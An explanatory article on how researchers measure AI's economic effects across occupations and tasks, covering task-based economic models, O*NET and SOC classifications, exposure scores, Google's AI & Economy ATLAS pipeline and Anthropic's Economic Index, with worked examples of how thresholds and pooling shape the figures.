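# Tracking the economic effects of AI across occupations and tasks: Google's AI &amp; Economy ATLAS and other measurement projects

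## What AI trackers try to measure: jobs, tasks, exposure and use

AI trackers are research projects that measure where people use artificial intelligence in the economy, who uses it, for which work tasks, and with what effect on productivity and jobs. AI companies run some of them. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) sorts about 15 million exchanges with the company's Gemini models into occupations, work tasks and household activities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published comparable studies of their own products. Academic economists and central banks run other trackers, using surveys or employment records. The results often disagree, but nearly all of these projects start from the same idea of what a job is and use the same government lists to describe it.

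### A job as a bundle of tasks

Machines usually take over parts of a job rather than all of it, and economists have built their models of technology and work around that observation. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) divided work into tasks, such as moving an object, calculating, passing on information or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which ones a computer could do. Computers of the time could do any task with rules explicit enough to program, such as monitoring the temperature on a steel finishing line. They called these tasks routine. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules. The range of tasks software can do has grown a lot since 2003 and now includes both of these, but economists still analyze work task by task.

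Their example of the cash machine shows that a machine can take over a worker's tasks without resembling the worker. A cash machine cannot verify a signature or chat while counting out change, but it took over much of what bank tellers did. Tellers kept the tasks that the machine could not do, and the effect on them depends on whether those tasks became more or less valuable.

A small model shows why they can become worth more. In slightly simplified notation, Autor and colleagues write output as

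Q = (R + C)^(1−a) × N^a

where R is routine labour, N is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much nonroutine work matters. Computers and routine workers share a bracket because either can do the routine part, so competition ties routine pay to the price of computing. Nonroutine labour stands outside the bracket, and each unit of it yields more when it has more routine input to work with. Take a = ½ and let the price of computing fall by half. Firms then use four times as much routine input per unit of nonroutine work, pay for a unit of routine work halves, and pay for a unit of nonroutine work doubles. A worker whose day mixes the two may gain or lose, depending on the mix and on how easily the worker can shift from one to the other.

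American data from 1960 to 1998 are consistent with this account. From the 1970s on, workers did less routine work and more analytic and interactive work, especially in the industries that computerised fastest. Almost half of this shift's estimated effect on demand for college-educated workers came from task changes within occupations that kept the same name. Counting workers by job title would have missed those changes, which is the practical argument for tracking tasks.

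Pay per task doesn't determine headcount, which also depends on how much work customers order. Suppose an office writes 100 reports a month at ten hours each, and AI takes over four of the ten hours. Those reports now take 600 hours of human work, down from 1,000. The office needs more labour than before only if cheaper reports raise orders above about 167 a month. With fewer orders than that, it needs fewer people, even if the remaining staff find the tool useful.

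In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) distinguish a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks from people, from a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks appear that people do better than machines. They attribute the slower growth of employment in the preceding three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. A tracker built on a fixed list of tasks can measure displacement better than reinstatement, because a new kind of work is missing from the list until somebody adds it.

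### The official lists

The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is the US government's list of occupations. Its four levels run from 23 major groups through minor groups and broad occupations to 867 detailed occupations. Medical secretaries, for example, have the code 43-6013. The first two digits stand for office and administrative support, the third narrows that to secretaries and administrative assistants, and the full code distinguishes medical secretaries from legal and executive ones. Official employment and wage statistics use the same codes, so a researcher who sorts AI use by SOC code can compare it with the number of people in each occupation and what they earn.

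Researchers use O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, to find out what people in an occupation do. Its current release has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements, plus 338 new or revised statements that await data collection. According to O*NET's *Task Statements*, each task belongs to exactly one occupation. A task is core if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance is at least 3 on a five-point scale. Otherwise, it is supplemental. O*NET's *Medical Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* lists tasks such as answering telephones, scheduling appointments and surgeries, completing insurance claim forms, greeting visitors and sending out medical records. Answering telephones has an importance rating of 91 out of 100, and scheduling has a rating of 88.

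The total number of occupations depends on which classification a study uses. Iscenko and colleagues use 923 O*NET occupations for some results and 761 where they need official employment figures, which come in coarser categories. Percentages "of all occupations" from two trackers may therefore be based on different totals.

Task statements are very specific, so O*NET also links them to 2,087 Detailed Work Activities, which different occupations can share. Those for paralegals and legal assistants include keeping legal documents in order and researching legal materials. These broader activities lose some of the detail in the tasks. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study of which jobs language models could affect, gives the example of "Execute sales or other financial transactions", which covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques and an online merchant e-mailing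 a confirmation. Task statements, on the other hand, can list the same work more than once. Kindergarten and elementary school teachers have a word-for-word identical task about involving parent volunteers, which O*NET files as two tasks.

Neither list covers life outside paid work. For that, Google's researchers used the American Time Use Survey, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks people how they spent a single day. The answers are sorted into activities such as housework, travel, leisure or dealing with government services, using a coding list called a lexicon. Since the survey also records how long each activity took, researchers can compare an activity's share of AI use with its share of people's time.

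### Exposure: what AI could do

In the medical secretary's case, a researcher could ask whether AI can speed up the work (exposure), how many secretaries use it (adoption), how much they use it (intensity), or how it has changed the clinic's output, pay and staffing (effect). These four quantities are separate but easy to confuse.

Exposure is a prediction of the extent to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. The best-known scores come from Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Human raters and GPT-4 labelled tasks and activities using the same rubric. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, with a result good enough that the recipient would not notice or care that AI had helped. It scores 0.5 if halving the time would need extra software on top of the model,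 and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with core tasks counting double.

The table applies that rubric to five of the medical secretary's tasks. The labels are illustrative, and the study's own ratings may differ.

| Task | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer telephones and direct calls | 0.5 | A text model needs added software to handle speech and route calls |
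| Schedule and confirm appointments | 0.5 | The rubric gives restaurant reservations the same label |
| Complete insurance or other claim forms | 1 | The model can turn supplied details into text of a set form |
| Greet visitors and direct them | 0 | The task happens in person |
| Transmit correspondence or medical records | 0.5 | The model needs a connection to mail and records systems |

If all five tasks are core, the score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.5. A stricter rater might say that the claim forms require extra software to access the patient's file, which would lower the score to 0.4. Such differences are common, with human raters and GPT-4 agreeing on the label only about 66% of the time. The human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations.

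How to count the extra software matters more. The secretary scores 0.2 if only the unaided model counts and 0.8 if software-assisted tasks count in full. The version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science* in 2024 estimated that language models alone could affect over half the tasks in roughly 1.8% of jobs. Including current and likely future software raised the figure to just over 46%. Any quoted "share of jobs exposed to AI" therefore depends on whether that software is counted in full, in part or not at all.

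A score of 0.5 also does not mean that AI would save half the secretary's time. A task that AI shortens by 40% scores 0, a task that it shortens by 95% scores no higher than one that it halves, and the average ignores how many hours each task takes. Eloundou and colleagues call the threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because raters could easily interpret it. The scores are also dated, because the rubric describes a model that handles about 2,000 words of context and has no facts from the past year unless the user supplies them. Current models no longer have either limit, so a low score may only reflect what a model could not do in early 2023.

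The scores also do not distinguish automation, in which AI does a task in place of a person, from augmentation, in which AI helps a person do it. The study treats exposure as a proxy for economic impact of either kind.

### Adoption, intensity and effect

The adoption rate is the share of workers in an occupation who use AI in their work, or the share of workers doing a given task who use AI for it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) estimates it task by task from a national survey. High exposure does not guarantee high adoption. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) give an example close to a medical secretary's work: authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. This task has the top exposure score, and they think the score is right, but they had not observed Anthropic's Claude doing it. Legal restrictions,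 special software requirements and the need for a human check can all limit use. For this reason, Anthropic's measure of observed exposure combines predicted capability with recorded use.

Intensity is how much AI users use AI, measured for example in interactions or hours per week. An AI company's records do not show intensity directly for each occupation, but the company can calculate a usage share, the part of all recorded interactions that it assigns to an occupation or task. An occupation's share depends on the number of people who hold it, multiplied by the fraction of them who use AI and how often those users do so. For example, an occupation of 100,000 people in which 80% use AI ten times a week produces 800,000 weekly interactions, the same as an occupation of a million people in which 20% use it four times a week. Their usage shares are equal, although a worker in the smaller occupation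 is four times as likely to use AI. Dividing by employment removes the effect of occupation size, but does not separate the fraction of workers who use AI from how often they use it. Bick and colleagues note that several employment studies nonetheless use shares of chat logs as a stand-in for exposure. They consider this measure likely to be inaccurate, mainly because of how classifiers sort the chats.

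Changes in a share over time can also mislead. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two AI models. Between June and August 2024, the share of comparisons that went to Anthropic's Claude models fell from 34.6% to 16.4%. Claude still won about as often against the same opponents, with the mix of Claude models held fixed, but fourteen newly added models took up 57% of the later comparisons. An occupation's share of AI use could likewise fall because people in other occupations started using AI, even if its own members used it as much as before.

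An effect is a change in output, pay or employment that would not have happened without AI. Even excellent usage data are not enough to measure it. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that a completed conversation does not guarantee that the user reached a goal, saved time or produced anything of economic value.

Statistical analysis of published shares and ratios does not close the gap either. Bertamini and colleagues prove this for the hiring index published by OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy observatory. The index subtracts the growth of all hiring from the growth of AI-skilled hiring, so it rises when firms hire more AI specialists and also when they hire fewer other workers. Without the two underlying counts, which the publisher withholds, a regression of employment on the index can yield a positive or negative coefficient when AI has no effect, or zero when it has one. Releasing the level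 of total hiring would remove part of the ambiguity, but it would not account for a downturn that reduces both AI hiring and employment.

An average exposure score doesn't show how exposure is spread across a job's tasks, which may also affect employment. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which employment might change only once AI has reached every task in a job. In that model, a clinic could keep as many secretaries as before, despite a score of 0.5, as long as somebody has to greet the patients. They also cite work by Hampole and colleagues, who argue that higher average exposure lowers demand for labour but that concentration of exposure in a few tasks can counteract this.

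Researchers study these quantities in three ways. Some take a provider's usage log, which records what people typed to an AI product and what it answered, and sort the contents by occupation and task. Others ask workers and firms whether they use AI, and for what. Still others use employment records, such as payrolls and official labour surveys, to compare the occupations most exposed to AI with the rest.

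## Measuring from a company's own logs: how Google's ATLAS works

A company that runs an AI product already has a record of what people ask it to do. Google's ATLAS (Activity, Task, Landscape and Adoption Study) uses two weeks of these records. Its headline numbers are easy to misread because their meaning depends on choices Google made when turning conversations into statistics.

### The case for logs

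Iscenko and Strand (2026), in *Understanding the AI economy*, argue that AI's benefits for workers and the economy are not guaranteed, and that society needs evidence of how people use AI before it can steer the outcome. Exposure scores are predictions, so they do not provide that evidence. Researchers can ask about actual use in a survey, but respondents have to remember what they did and may disagree about what counts as AI. A usage log records each request when the user makes it, so a question about a spreadsheet formula is in the log even if the user later forgets asking it.

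Logs are also large enough to study small occupations. A survey of 10,000 workers would reach about ten people in an occupation that employs one worker in a thousand, too few to tell which of their tasks involve AI. The Gemini App has over 900 million monthly users, and AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, has over a billion. A small sample of that use, combined with requests from software, contained more than ten thousand conversations about three tasks that car mechanics do.

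Because users type whatever they like, a log can contain uses that survey designers would not have thought to ask about. Google can also apply the same method to paid work and housework, and to more than 150 countries. The results come fairly quickly too. Google published ATLAS on 23 July 2026, about three months after the last conversation in it.

A log does not contain the user's job title, the parts of the task done elsewhere or how anyone used the answer. Google has to infer the occupation from the text, and most of the work behind ATLAS goes into that inference.

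### From a conversation to an occupation

Between 6 and 19 April 2026, Google drew about 5 million interactions each from the Gemini App, AI Mode and the Gemini API. In the first two, an interaction is a whole conversation. In the API, it is a single request and its response, because the API has no lasting identifier for a conversation. Google left out queries of fewer than ten tokens (words or pieces of words), requests from its own staff accounts and requests that produced no answer, for example because they broke the usage rules. The API sample contains only free requests, because Google does not log the text of paid ones.

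Suppose a medical secretary asks the Gemini App to write a letter to an insurer that has rejected a patient's claim. Automatic filters first remove personal data, such as contact details, financial records and health information. Google also replaces the identifiers in the log with new ones that do not link back to the original log.

A Gemini model then classifies the conversation as work or non-work. Work means a task that someone performs as part of active employment. Job hunting, interview practice, academic study and most general upskilling count as non-work, even if they help a person's career. The remaining classification steps use summaries instead of the original text.

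The summary of a work conversation contains one or two sentences on the professional task the request probably contributes to, and a list of the specialised knowledge and tools involved. The secretary's summary might mention a letter contesting a rejected insurance claim, with medical billing as the specialised knowledge. The system discards the full text once it has the summary, and no person ever reads the conversation.

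Next, a Google DeepMind tool called OCTO (Observation Clustering and Taxonomy Organisation) groups similar summaries. It converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Comparing every pair among a million summaries would take about 500 billion comparisons, so OCTO gives each embedding a short code that similar embeddings tend to share and compares only summaries with the same code. It repeats this with different codes to find pairs it missed. OCTO then links similar summaries in a network and merges the closest neighbours in repeated rounds. Settings for the target cluster size and the weakest acceptable link determine how far the merging goes.

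The secretary's letter might be clustered with other letters about rejected claims, including some by billing clerks or doctors. Gemini writes a title and description for each cluster from a sample of its summaries, with summaries from neighbouring clusters for contrast. To protect privacy, Google deletes every cluster with fewer than ten users. This left 550,407 clusters covering 14,653,926 interactions, or about 27 per cluster.

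Gemini then assigns each work cluster to an occupation and a task. Following the official lists from the top would take five choices, one for each of the four SOC levels and one for the task. A mistake at one level puts the right answer out of reach at the next. If the model chose correctly 90% of the time at each level, it would arrive at the right task only 59% of the time. Google found in tests that this route worked poorly, so it replaced the top three levels with 34 groups of its own, which contain about 30 occupation titles each on average. Three choices at 90% would give 73%. (These rates only illustrate the reasoning. Google's measured accuracy for exact tasks is far lower.)

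At each level, Google gives the model the cluster's description and a list of categories with their descriptions, and the model can answer only with a category from the list. Google shuffles the list every time because language models are more likely to choose options in certain positions. It classifies non-work clusters the same way, using the time-use lexicon, which has 17 major categories and 456 detailed ones.

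ATLAS assigns the same occupation and task to every interaction in a cluster, so a doctor's use of Gemini to write a letter to an insurer may count towards the figure for medical secretaries. Iscenko and colleagues describe their labels as probabilistic and trust the broad occupation groups more than the detailed ones. The safest reading of an occupation's figure is the amount of Gemini use that resembles its work, since the users may hold other jobs.

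Finally, Google weights interactions by the true volume of each product in each country, because equal samples from products of unequal size would distort the totals. About 13% of the use of the two chat products is for work. For the API, Google puts the share at 98.8%, assuming that every paid request is for work. Without weighting, API requests would probably make up more than three-quarters of the work interactions in a sample split evenly between the three products.

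The weights do not correct for the difference in units. A secretary's conversation of twenty messages counts once, while software that sends twenty API requests to do the same job counts twenty times. Google treats interactions from the three products as equivalent in its occupation figures, but acknowledges that they may differ in important ways. Google included the API because much AI use for programming goes through it.

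### Which occupations appear

Google counts an occupation as covered if at least 50 users worldwide appear in the sample under its tasks. Of 761 occupations, 68% are covered, and they account for 88.4% of US employment. Iscenko and Strand round this employment share to 90%.

The 88.4% includes every American worker in a covered occupation, with or without a Gemini account, so it does not mean that nearly nine in ten American workers use AI. Google counts all of an occupation's American workers once 50 people have used Gemini for its tasks, even if those 50 people live in Brazil and India. It uses US employment because it has no worldwide figures with the same occupation codes. The 88.4% shows that AI use has spread beyond a few specialised jobs, but gives very little indication of how many people in each job use it.

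Google also says it covers more than 800 occupations, although 68% of 761 is about 520. The larger number presumably comes from using the more detailed O*NET list of occupations and a minimum below 50 users.

Coverage is widest in groups with a lot of office work, such as computing, law and management. The volume of use follows a somewhat different pattern, as legal occupations generate a modest number of interactions even though nearly all kinds of legal job appear. The occupations most overrepresented relative to their share of US employment include financial analysts, market research analysts, software developers and network administrators. Home health aides, fast food workers, cashiers and retail salespeople are among the most underrepresented. The largest occupations with no observed use include food preparation workers, fast food cooks and short-term substitute teachers.

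An occupation can be missing because its workers do not use Gemini for their jobs, or because the privacy rules removed the little use there was. The two sampled weeks included the run-up to the US tax deadline, and Iscenko and colleagues warn that questions about tax may have made related occupations more prominent.

Manual trades appear as well, although nearly a third of heavily physical occupations show no use. Industrial machinery mechanics account for thousands of interactions about test results and error messages from machines. Conversations about car mechanics' work concern testing components, rewiring systems and inspecting parts for wear, and are more than twice as likely as the average work conversation to involve images or video. In these jobs AI mostly supplies information to someone who then does the physical work.

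That is good evidence that AI use reaches beyond offices, but it depends heavily on the first classification step. Repairing one's own vehicle is one of the household activities most overrepresented in ATLAS compared with the time Americans spend on it. A mechanic and a car owner with the same faulty sensor could type almost identical questions. Unless one of them mentions a customer or a workshop, the model has little basis for classifying which conversation is work.

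### How much of the use is for work

In the Gemini App and AI Mode, 13.5% of conversations are for work. Leisure and socialising account for 26.4%, education for 20.7% and household activities for 11%. The work share would be larger under a broader definition, since a nurse's conversations while studying for a qualification would probably count as education.

Google uses this share to estimate that between 135 and 260 million people a month use the two products for work. The lower number matches 13.5% of a billion, as if all Gemini App users also used AI Mode. The higher one is close to 13.5% of 1.9 billion, as if no one used both. But the 13.5% is a share of conversations, and the share of people who use the products for work could be much higher or lower. If one in seven of each user's conversations were for work, the share of conversations would be about 14%, but every user would be using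 AI for work. If a small group of professionals produced all the work conversations, the number of work users could be far below Google's range. The estimate is useful for judging the size of the sample, but too rough to use as an adoption figure.

### What a task saturation of 21% means

Coverage shows only that some people have used AI somewhere in an occupation. Google measures depth with task saturation, the share of an occupation's O*NET tasks for which at least 25 users worldwide appear in the sample. About a fifth of all O*NET tasks meet that threshold. No task meets it in 29% of the 923 occupations used for this measure, including stockers and order fillers, refuse collectors and police patrol officers. The median saturation among the other 71% is 21%, and it would be lower if all occupations were included.

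Few occupations have high saturation, but those that do employ a lot of people:

| Share of tasks with at least 25 users | Share of occupations | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter | About 30% | 44–50% |
| At least half | 11% | 26–31% |
| At least three-quarters | 3% | 9–10% |

The employment figures are ranges because one official employment category can contain several O*NET occupations. Google counts a category toward the lower end only if all of its occupations meet the threshold, and toward the upper end if at least one does.

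Part of the difference between the two columns may come from the threshold, which is 25 users per task whether an occupation has 5,000 people or a million. A large occupation can therefore reach it with a much lower rate of use. Occupations with more than three-quarters of their tasks saturated include human resources specialists, software testers and document management specialists.

Kindergarten teachers, middle school special education teachers, midwives and university teachers of English are among the least saturated occupations with any AI use. Kindergarten teachers may rank low partly because O*NET words one of their tasks the same way as a task for elementary school teachers, and Gemini has to choose one occupation for each cluster. If it chooses elementary school teachers, the kindergarten task can look unused even if kindergarten teachers use AI for it.

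Task saturation does not measure the share of tasks for which an individual worker uses AI, though Google's wording makes the 21% figure sound as if it does. Iscenko and colleagues write that, at the median, workers use AI for roughly one in five of the tasks in their occupation. Axios' *Google* (2026), a news report on the launch, went further and gave 21% as the share of tasks for which the average worker uses AI.

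In a hypothetical occupation with 20 tasks and 100,000 workers, four of the tasks have exactly 25 users each in the sample, and the other 16 have none. Saturation is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%, which is close to the ATLAS median. At most 100 people, or 0.1% of the workforce, produced that result. Each used AI for 5% of the tasks if they are 100 different people, or for 20% if the same 25 people appear under all four tasks. The sample contains no evidence that the rest of the workforce used AI, but saturation would still be 20% if all of them used it for the same four tasks.

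Saturation is therefore a share of tasks, not a share of workers like an adoption rate. Because it combines the tasks of different people, it can be much higher than the share of tasks for which any one of them uses AI.

It can also be too low, because the sample contains only a small fraction of Gemini's users. The two chat products contributed nearly 10 million interactions, roughly 1.3 million of them for work. Google roughly estimates that Gemini has at least 135 million monthly work users, so the sample includes at most about one in a hundred of them. At that rate, 25 sampled users would represent at least 2,500 people. A task that 1,500 people a month do with Gemini might have 15 users in the sample and count as unused. People who use only ChatGPT, Claude or another company's product do not appear in the sample.

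Saturation counts each task equally, whether it takes up most of the week or an hour a month, so it doesn't measure a share of working time. The four tasks in the example could fill 5% of the working day or 60%. A task also counts in full even if AI helped with only a small part of it, such as the wording of one paragraph in a long report. Iscenko and colleagues recalculated saturation using O*NET's importance ratings and found little change in the overall distribution. This helps answer the objection that AI might be reaching only trivial tasks, but the ratings don't measure how much time each task takes.

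The measure still has some use despite these problems. Google's tests showed that exact task labels are often wrong, but these errors affect the number of interactions counted for a task more than whether the task appears at all. A few wrong labels don't change whether a popular task with hundreds of clusters counts as used, but they matter more for tasks near the threshold. An average cluster has about 27 interactions, so if nearly all of them come from different people, a single misplaced cluster is enough to make a task count as used. Use is also very uneven. The mean number of interactions among tasks that pass the threshold is more than five times the median, so a typical task has much less evidence behind it than the mean suggests.

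Saturation shows fairly well how AI use varies across an occupation's listed tasks. Software testers use AI for most of theirs, while midwives use it for only a few. Iscenko and colleagues suggest that the low median may support the view that AI mainly complements existing work. That is a reasonable reading of how the tasks are distributed, but saturation alone cannot show whether AI helped with a task or took it over.

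### How thresholds and pooling change the result

The two ATLAS thresholds can classify the same occupation differently. Suppose an occupation has 60 users spread evenly over 12 tasks. It is covered because it has more than 50 users, but its saturation is zero because each task has only five. An occupation with 30 users, all under one task, has positive saturation but is not covered. Neither threshold follows from economic theory. Lowering either would include more real but rare uses, along with more misclassified ones.

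The size of the sample has a similar effect. A task with ten users among 15 million interactions might have close to 50 in a sample five times as large, and would then count as used. A future edition of ATLAS with more data could report higher saturation even if AI use stayed the same. To measure a real change, Google would need to compare samples of equal size, from the same products and with the same thresholds.

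Pooling several samples also raises the figure. Suppose one report finds use in tasks 1 to 4 of a 20-task occupation, and the next finds it in tasks 3 to 6. Each report finds use in 20% of the tasks, which is below the one-quarter mark, but together they find it in six tasks, or 30%, which is above it. Pooling never removes a task, so adding a report can only raise the total or leave it unchanged.

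About 30% of occupations in ATLAS have AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. Iscenko and colleagues compare this with 36% in Anthropic's first report on Claude and 49% when Anthropic combined its reports. These figures do not establish that AI spread from about a third of occupations to half, or that Claude's users apply AI to more of their work than Gemini's users do. The increase from 36% to 49% partly reflects the pooling of reports, and Google's sampling and privacy rules differ from Anthropic's. Iscenko and colleagues describe their privacy rules as stricter and say that the figures are not entirely comparable.

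ATLAS finds fewer occupations above the one-quarter mark than Anthropic does, even though it has about seven times as many interactions. Anthropic's fourth report, published in January 2026, used 2 million conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Sample size alone therefore cannot explain Google's lower figure, but stricter filtering or a different mix of users could. To separate the two, someone would have to run both companies' logs through the same procedure, and neither company has published such a comparison.

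ATLAS cannot yet show a trend from its own data. At the start of October 2026, Google's *AI & Economy Research Program* page still listed version 1.0 as the only edition. Google plans to update the study often and to cover more of its products. The added products would give a fuller picture of AI use but make comparisons with the first edition harder.

### Use rises with earnings

To compare AI use with pay, Google calculates each occupation's usage intensity, which is the number of US interactions assigned to the occupation divided by the number of Americans employed in it. It then compares usage intensity with the occupation's median earnings. A 1% increase in earnings is associated with about 2.7% more use per worker, which implies that an occupation with twice the pay has about 6.4 times as much use per worker.

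Some of the link between pay and use reflects education, since better-paid occupations tend to employ more graduates. When Google accounts for the share of workers with a bachelor's degree, the 2.7% falls to about 1.9%, which implies 3.6 times as much use for twice the pay. At a given level of pay, each additional percentage point of graduates goes with about 0.8% more use per worker.

Google also shows the pattern in annual earnings. For the occupations with observed use, median earnings are $62,252 when weighted by employment, $82,919 when weighted by Gemini interactions, and $86,157 when weighted by tokens, which gives longer exchanges more influence.

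The gradient is steep enough that modest classification errors probably don't explain all of it, but its exact size is uncertain. The calculation leaves out occupations with no observed use. Several of the largest are low-paid kitchen jobs, so including them would probably make the gradient steeper. API use, however, may make the gradient look steeper than it is. One programmer's software can send many requests, and each counts as an interaction, which may exaggerate use per worker in well-paid computing occupations.

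The comparison is also between occupations, so it does not show whether the better-paid lawyers in a firm use AI more than their junior colleagues, or whether a well-paid occupation has more users or just more frequent ones. Iscenko and colleagues go beyond what it shows when they write that their data suggest high-earning workers adopt AI at the highest rates. Pay and education together explain about a third of the variation in use between occupations, and they point out that occupations with the same median pay can differ widely in how much they use Gemini.

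## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft measure use of their products

Anthropic published its first study of this kind in February 2025, seventeen months before ATLAS, and Microsoft and OpenAI followed later that year. All four companies use a language model to sort their logs, but they differ in which products they include, what they count as one use and whether they separate work from other uses. These choices partly explain why coding looks like the main use of Claude but a minor use of ChatGPT.

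### How Clio sorts conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, the tool that Anthropic uses to sort its logs. When a medical secretary asks for a letter to an insurer, for example, Clio first extracts facets of the conversation, such as its language, length and topic. It counts the messages directly and has Claude write a short description of the topic that leaves out private details.

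Clio then turns each description into an embedding and groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns every embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Claude gives each group a title and summary, and Clio arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy, from broad headings such as writing assistance to particular kinds of text.

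To protect privacy, Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude removes any group whose summary still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues could not guarantee privacy mathematically because Clio produces free text, so they checked a run of 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the final groups. Sorting 100,000 conversations cost them $48.81. At that rate, sorting a sample as large as Google's would cost about $7,300, so a company can easily afford to do it repeatedly.

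Anthropic also tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics it already knew. Clio identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing, which implies about 20 categories. This is good evidence that Clio's broad topics are accurate, but it doesn't show much about the accuracy of Anthropic's task figures, because choosing among about 20 topics is much easier than choosing among nearly 19,000 O*NET tasks.

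Google's OCTO has the same purpose, but it merges similar summaries step by step instead of dividing them among a fixed number of centres. More importantly, Google assigns task labels to whole clusters, while Anthropic's first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), labelled conversations one at a time. Handa and colleagues used Clio to arrange the O*NET tasks in a tree, and Claude worked down the tree to the best match for each conversation. A doctor's letter to an insurer can therefore get a different label from a secretary's, even if the two letters are similar. They also analysed clusters, and the results supported their main findings.

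### The Anthropic Economic Index from 2025 to 2026

That first report began a series called the Anthropic Economic Index. Its task figures come from one million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, in December 2024 and January 2025. Handa and colleagues left out business customers and the API, and tried to remove conversations unrelated to any occupation's tasks. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the remaining conversations, followed by arts, design and media with 10.3%.

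Handa and colleagues counted a task as used if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. ATLAS requires 25 users, so a task with ten users and 20 conversations would count in Anthropic's study but not in Google's. This lower threshold may be why Anthropic found more occupations with use in at least a quarter of their tasks, despite a much smaller sample. The results nearly agree at higher levels. Both studies found use in at least half the tasks of 11% of occupations, and the share with use in at least three-quarters was 4% in Anthropic's study and 3% in Google's. Since the samples and thresholds differ so much, the match may be a coincidence.

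Claude use peaked in the upper quarter of the wage range, which includes programmers, and was low both for waiters, near the bottom, and for anaesthetists, near the top. Google reports the relationship between pay and use as a single average slope, which cannot show whether use drops among the highest-paid workers.

Handa and colleagues also compared their results with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, who had predicted that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80% of US workers. In the Claude data, 57% of occupations showed use in at least a tenth of their tasks. Handa and colleagues interpreted this as adoption lagging behind the prediction. That is plausible, but they were comparing a share of occupations with a share of workers, and the two can differ widely, as they do in ATLAS.

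The *Anthropic Economic Index report* published on 15 September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) was a new edition that added data on differences between places and on businesses' use of Claude through the API. To compare countries, Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Denmark scores 2.1, which means its share of Claude use is about twice its share of the working-age population.

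In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) added five measures, which it calls economic primitives. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation:

- how complex the task is;
- what skills the user and the AI show;
- how much autonomy the user gives Claude;
- whether Claude succeeded;
- whether the purpose is work, education or personal use.

The question about purpose corrected a weakness in earlier editions. O*NET describes only paid work, so those editions had assigned a student's essay to an occupation. In November 2025, tasks from education and library occupations made up 15% of Claude.ai use, the second-largest group, and most of that use was help with coursework and teaching materials.

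The answers about success are harder to interpret because Claude judges its own success from the transcript. The transcript can show whether the secretary got a complete letter, but not whether the insurer paid. Still, Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, which matches results from tests of AI models.

The next edition, by Anthropic (2026), covers 5 to 12 February 2026. Between November and February, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, while the share for work hardly changed. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays, which shows that the choice of week can affect the results of a one-week sample.

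Short gaps between samples cause a similar problem for trends. Anthropic estimated from the change between August and November 2025 that use per person would even out across US states in two to five years. With three more months of data, it raised the estimate to five to nine years.

In the February data, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was about 3 points between users doing the same narrow task, and about 4 after Anthropic also accounted for country, model and purpose. This suggests that people get better at using Claude with practice, but the gap could also exist because people who got poor results in their first months stopped using Claude and so aren't in the sample.

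By June 2026, much of Claude's use no longer resembled a chat. Claude Code, which writes and runs software, and Cowork, which does other computer tasks, can both work for hours after a single request. For the June edition, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and reported chat and Cowork separately from the API.

Results depend heavily on when a sample is taken. In daily data, the share of chat and Cowork conversations that are personal rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and requests for recipes at 6 p.m. are 2.3 times their average level. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. This supports Google's warning about tax questions in ATLAS, although the distortion there is smaller than eightfold because ATLAS averages over two weeks.

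The June edition also uses a classifier to sort what Claude produced into more than 30 types of output. It found an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. The same type of output can serve different purposes. Plans and strategies, for example, were for work 44% of the time and for personal use 49% of the time. Output types also help in comparing products. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session for the same output contained one human prompt.

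Anthropic also compared outputs and occupations by the number of tokens they required. Better-paid occupations tended to require more tokens, in line with ATLAS, where weighting by tokens raised typical earnings. The link is loose, though, as pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth of the tokens.

Anthropic last updated the Index's public dashboard on 26 June 2026. Anthropic's next large study of use, *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), came out on 5 November and covers 207,000 research sessions, but only in science.

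### What Claude's users say about their jobs

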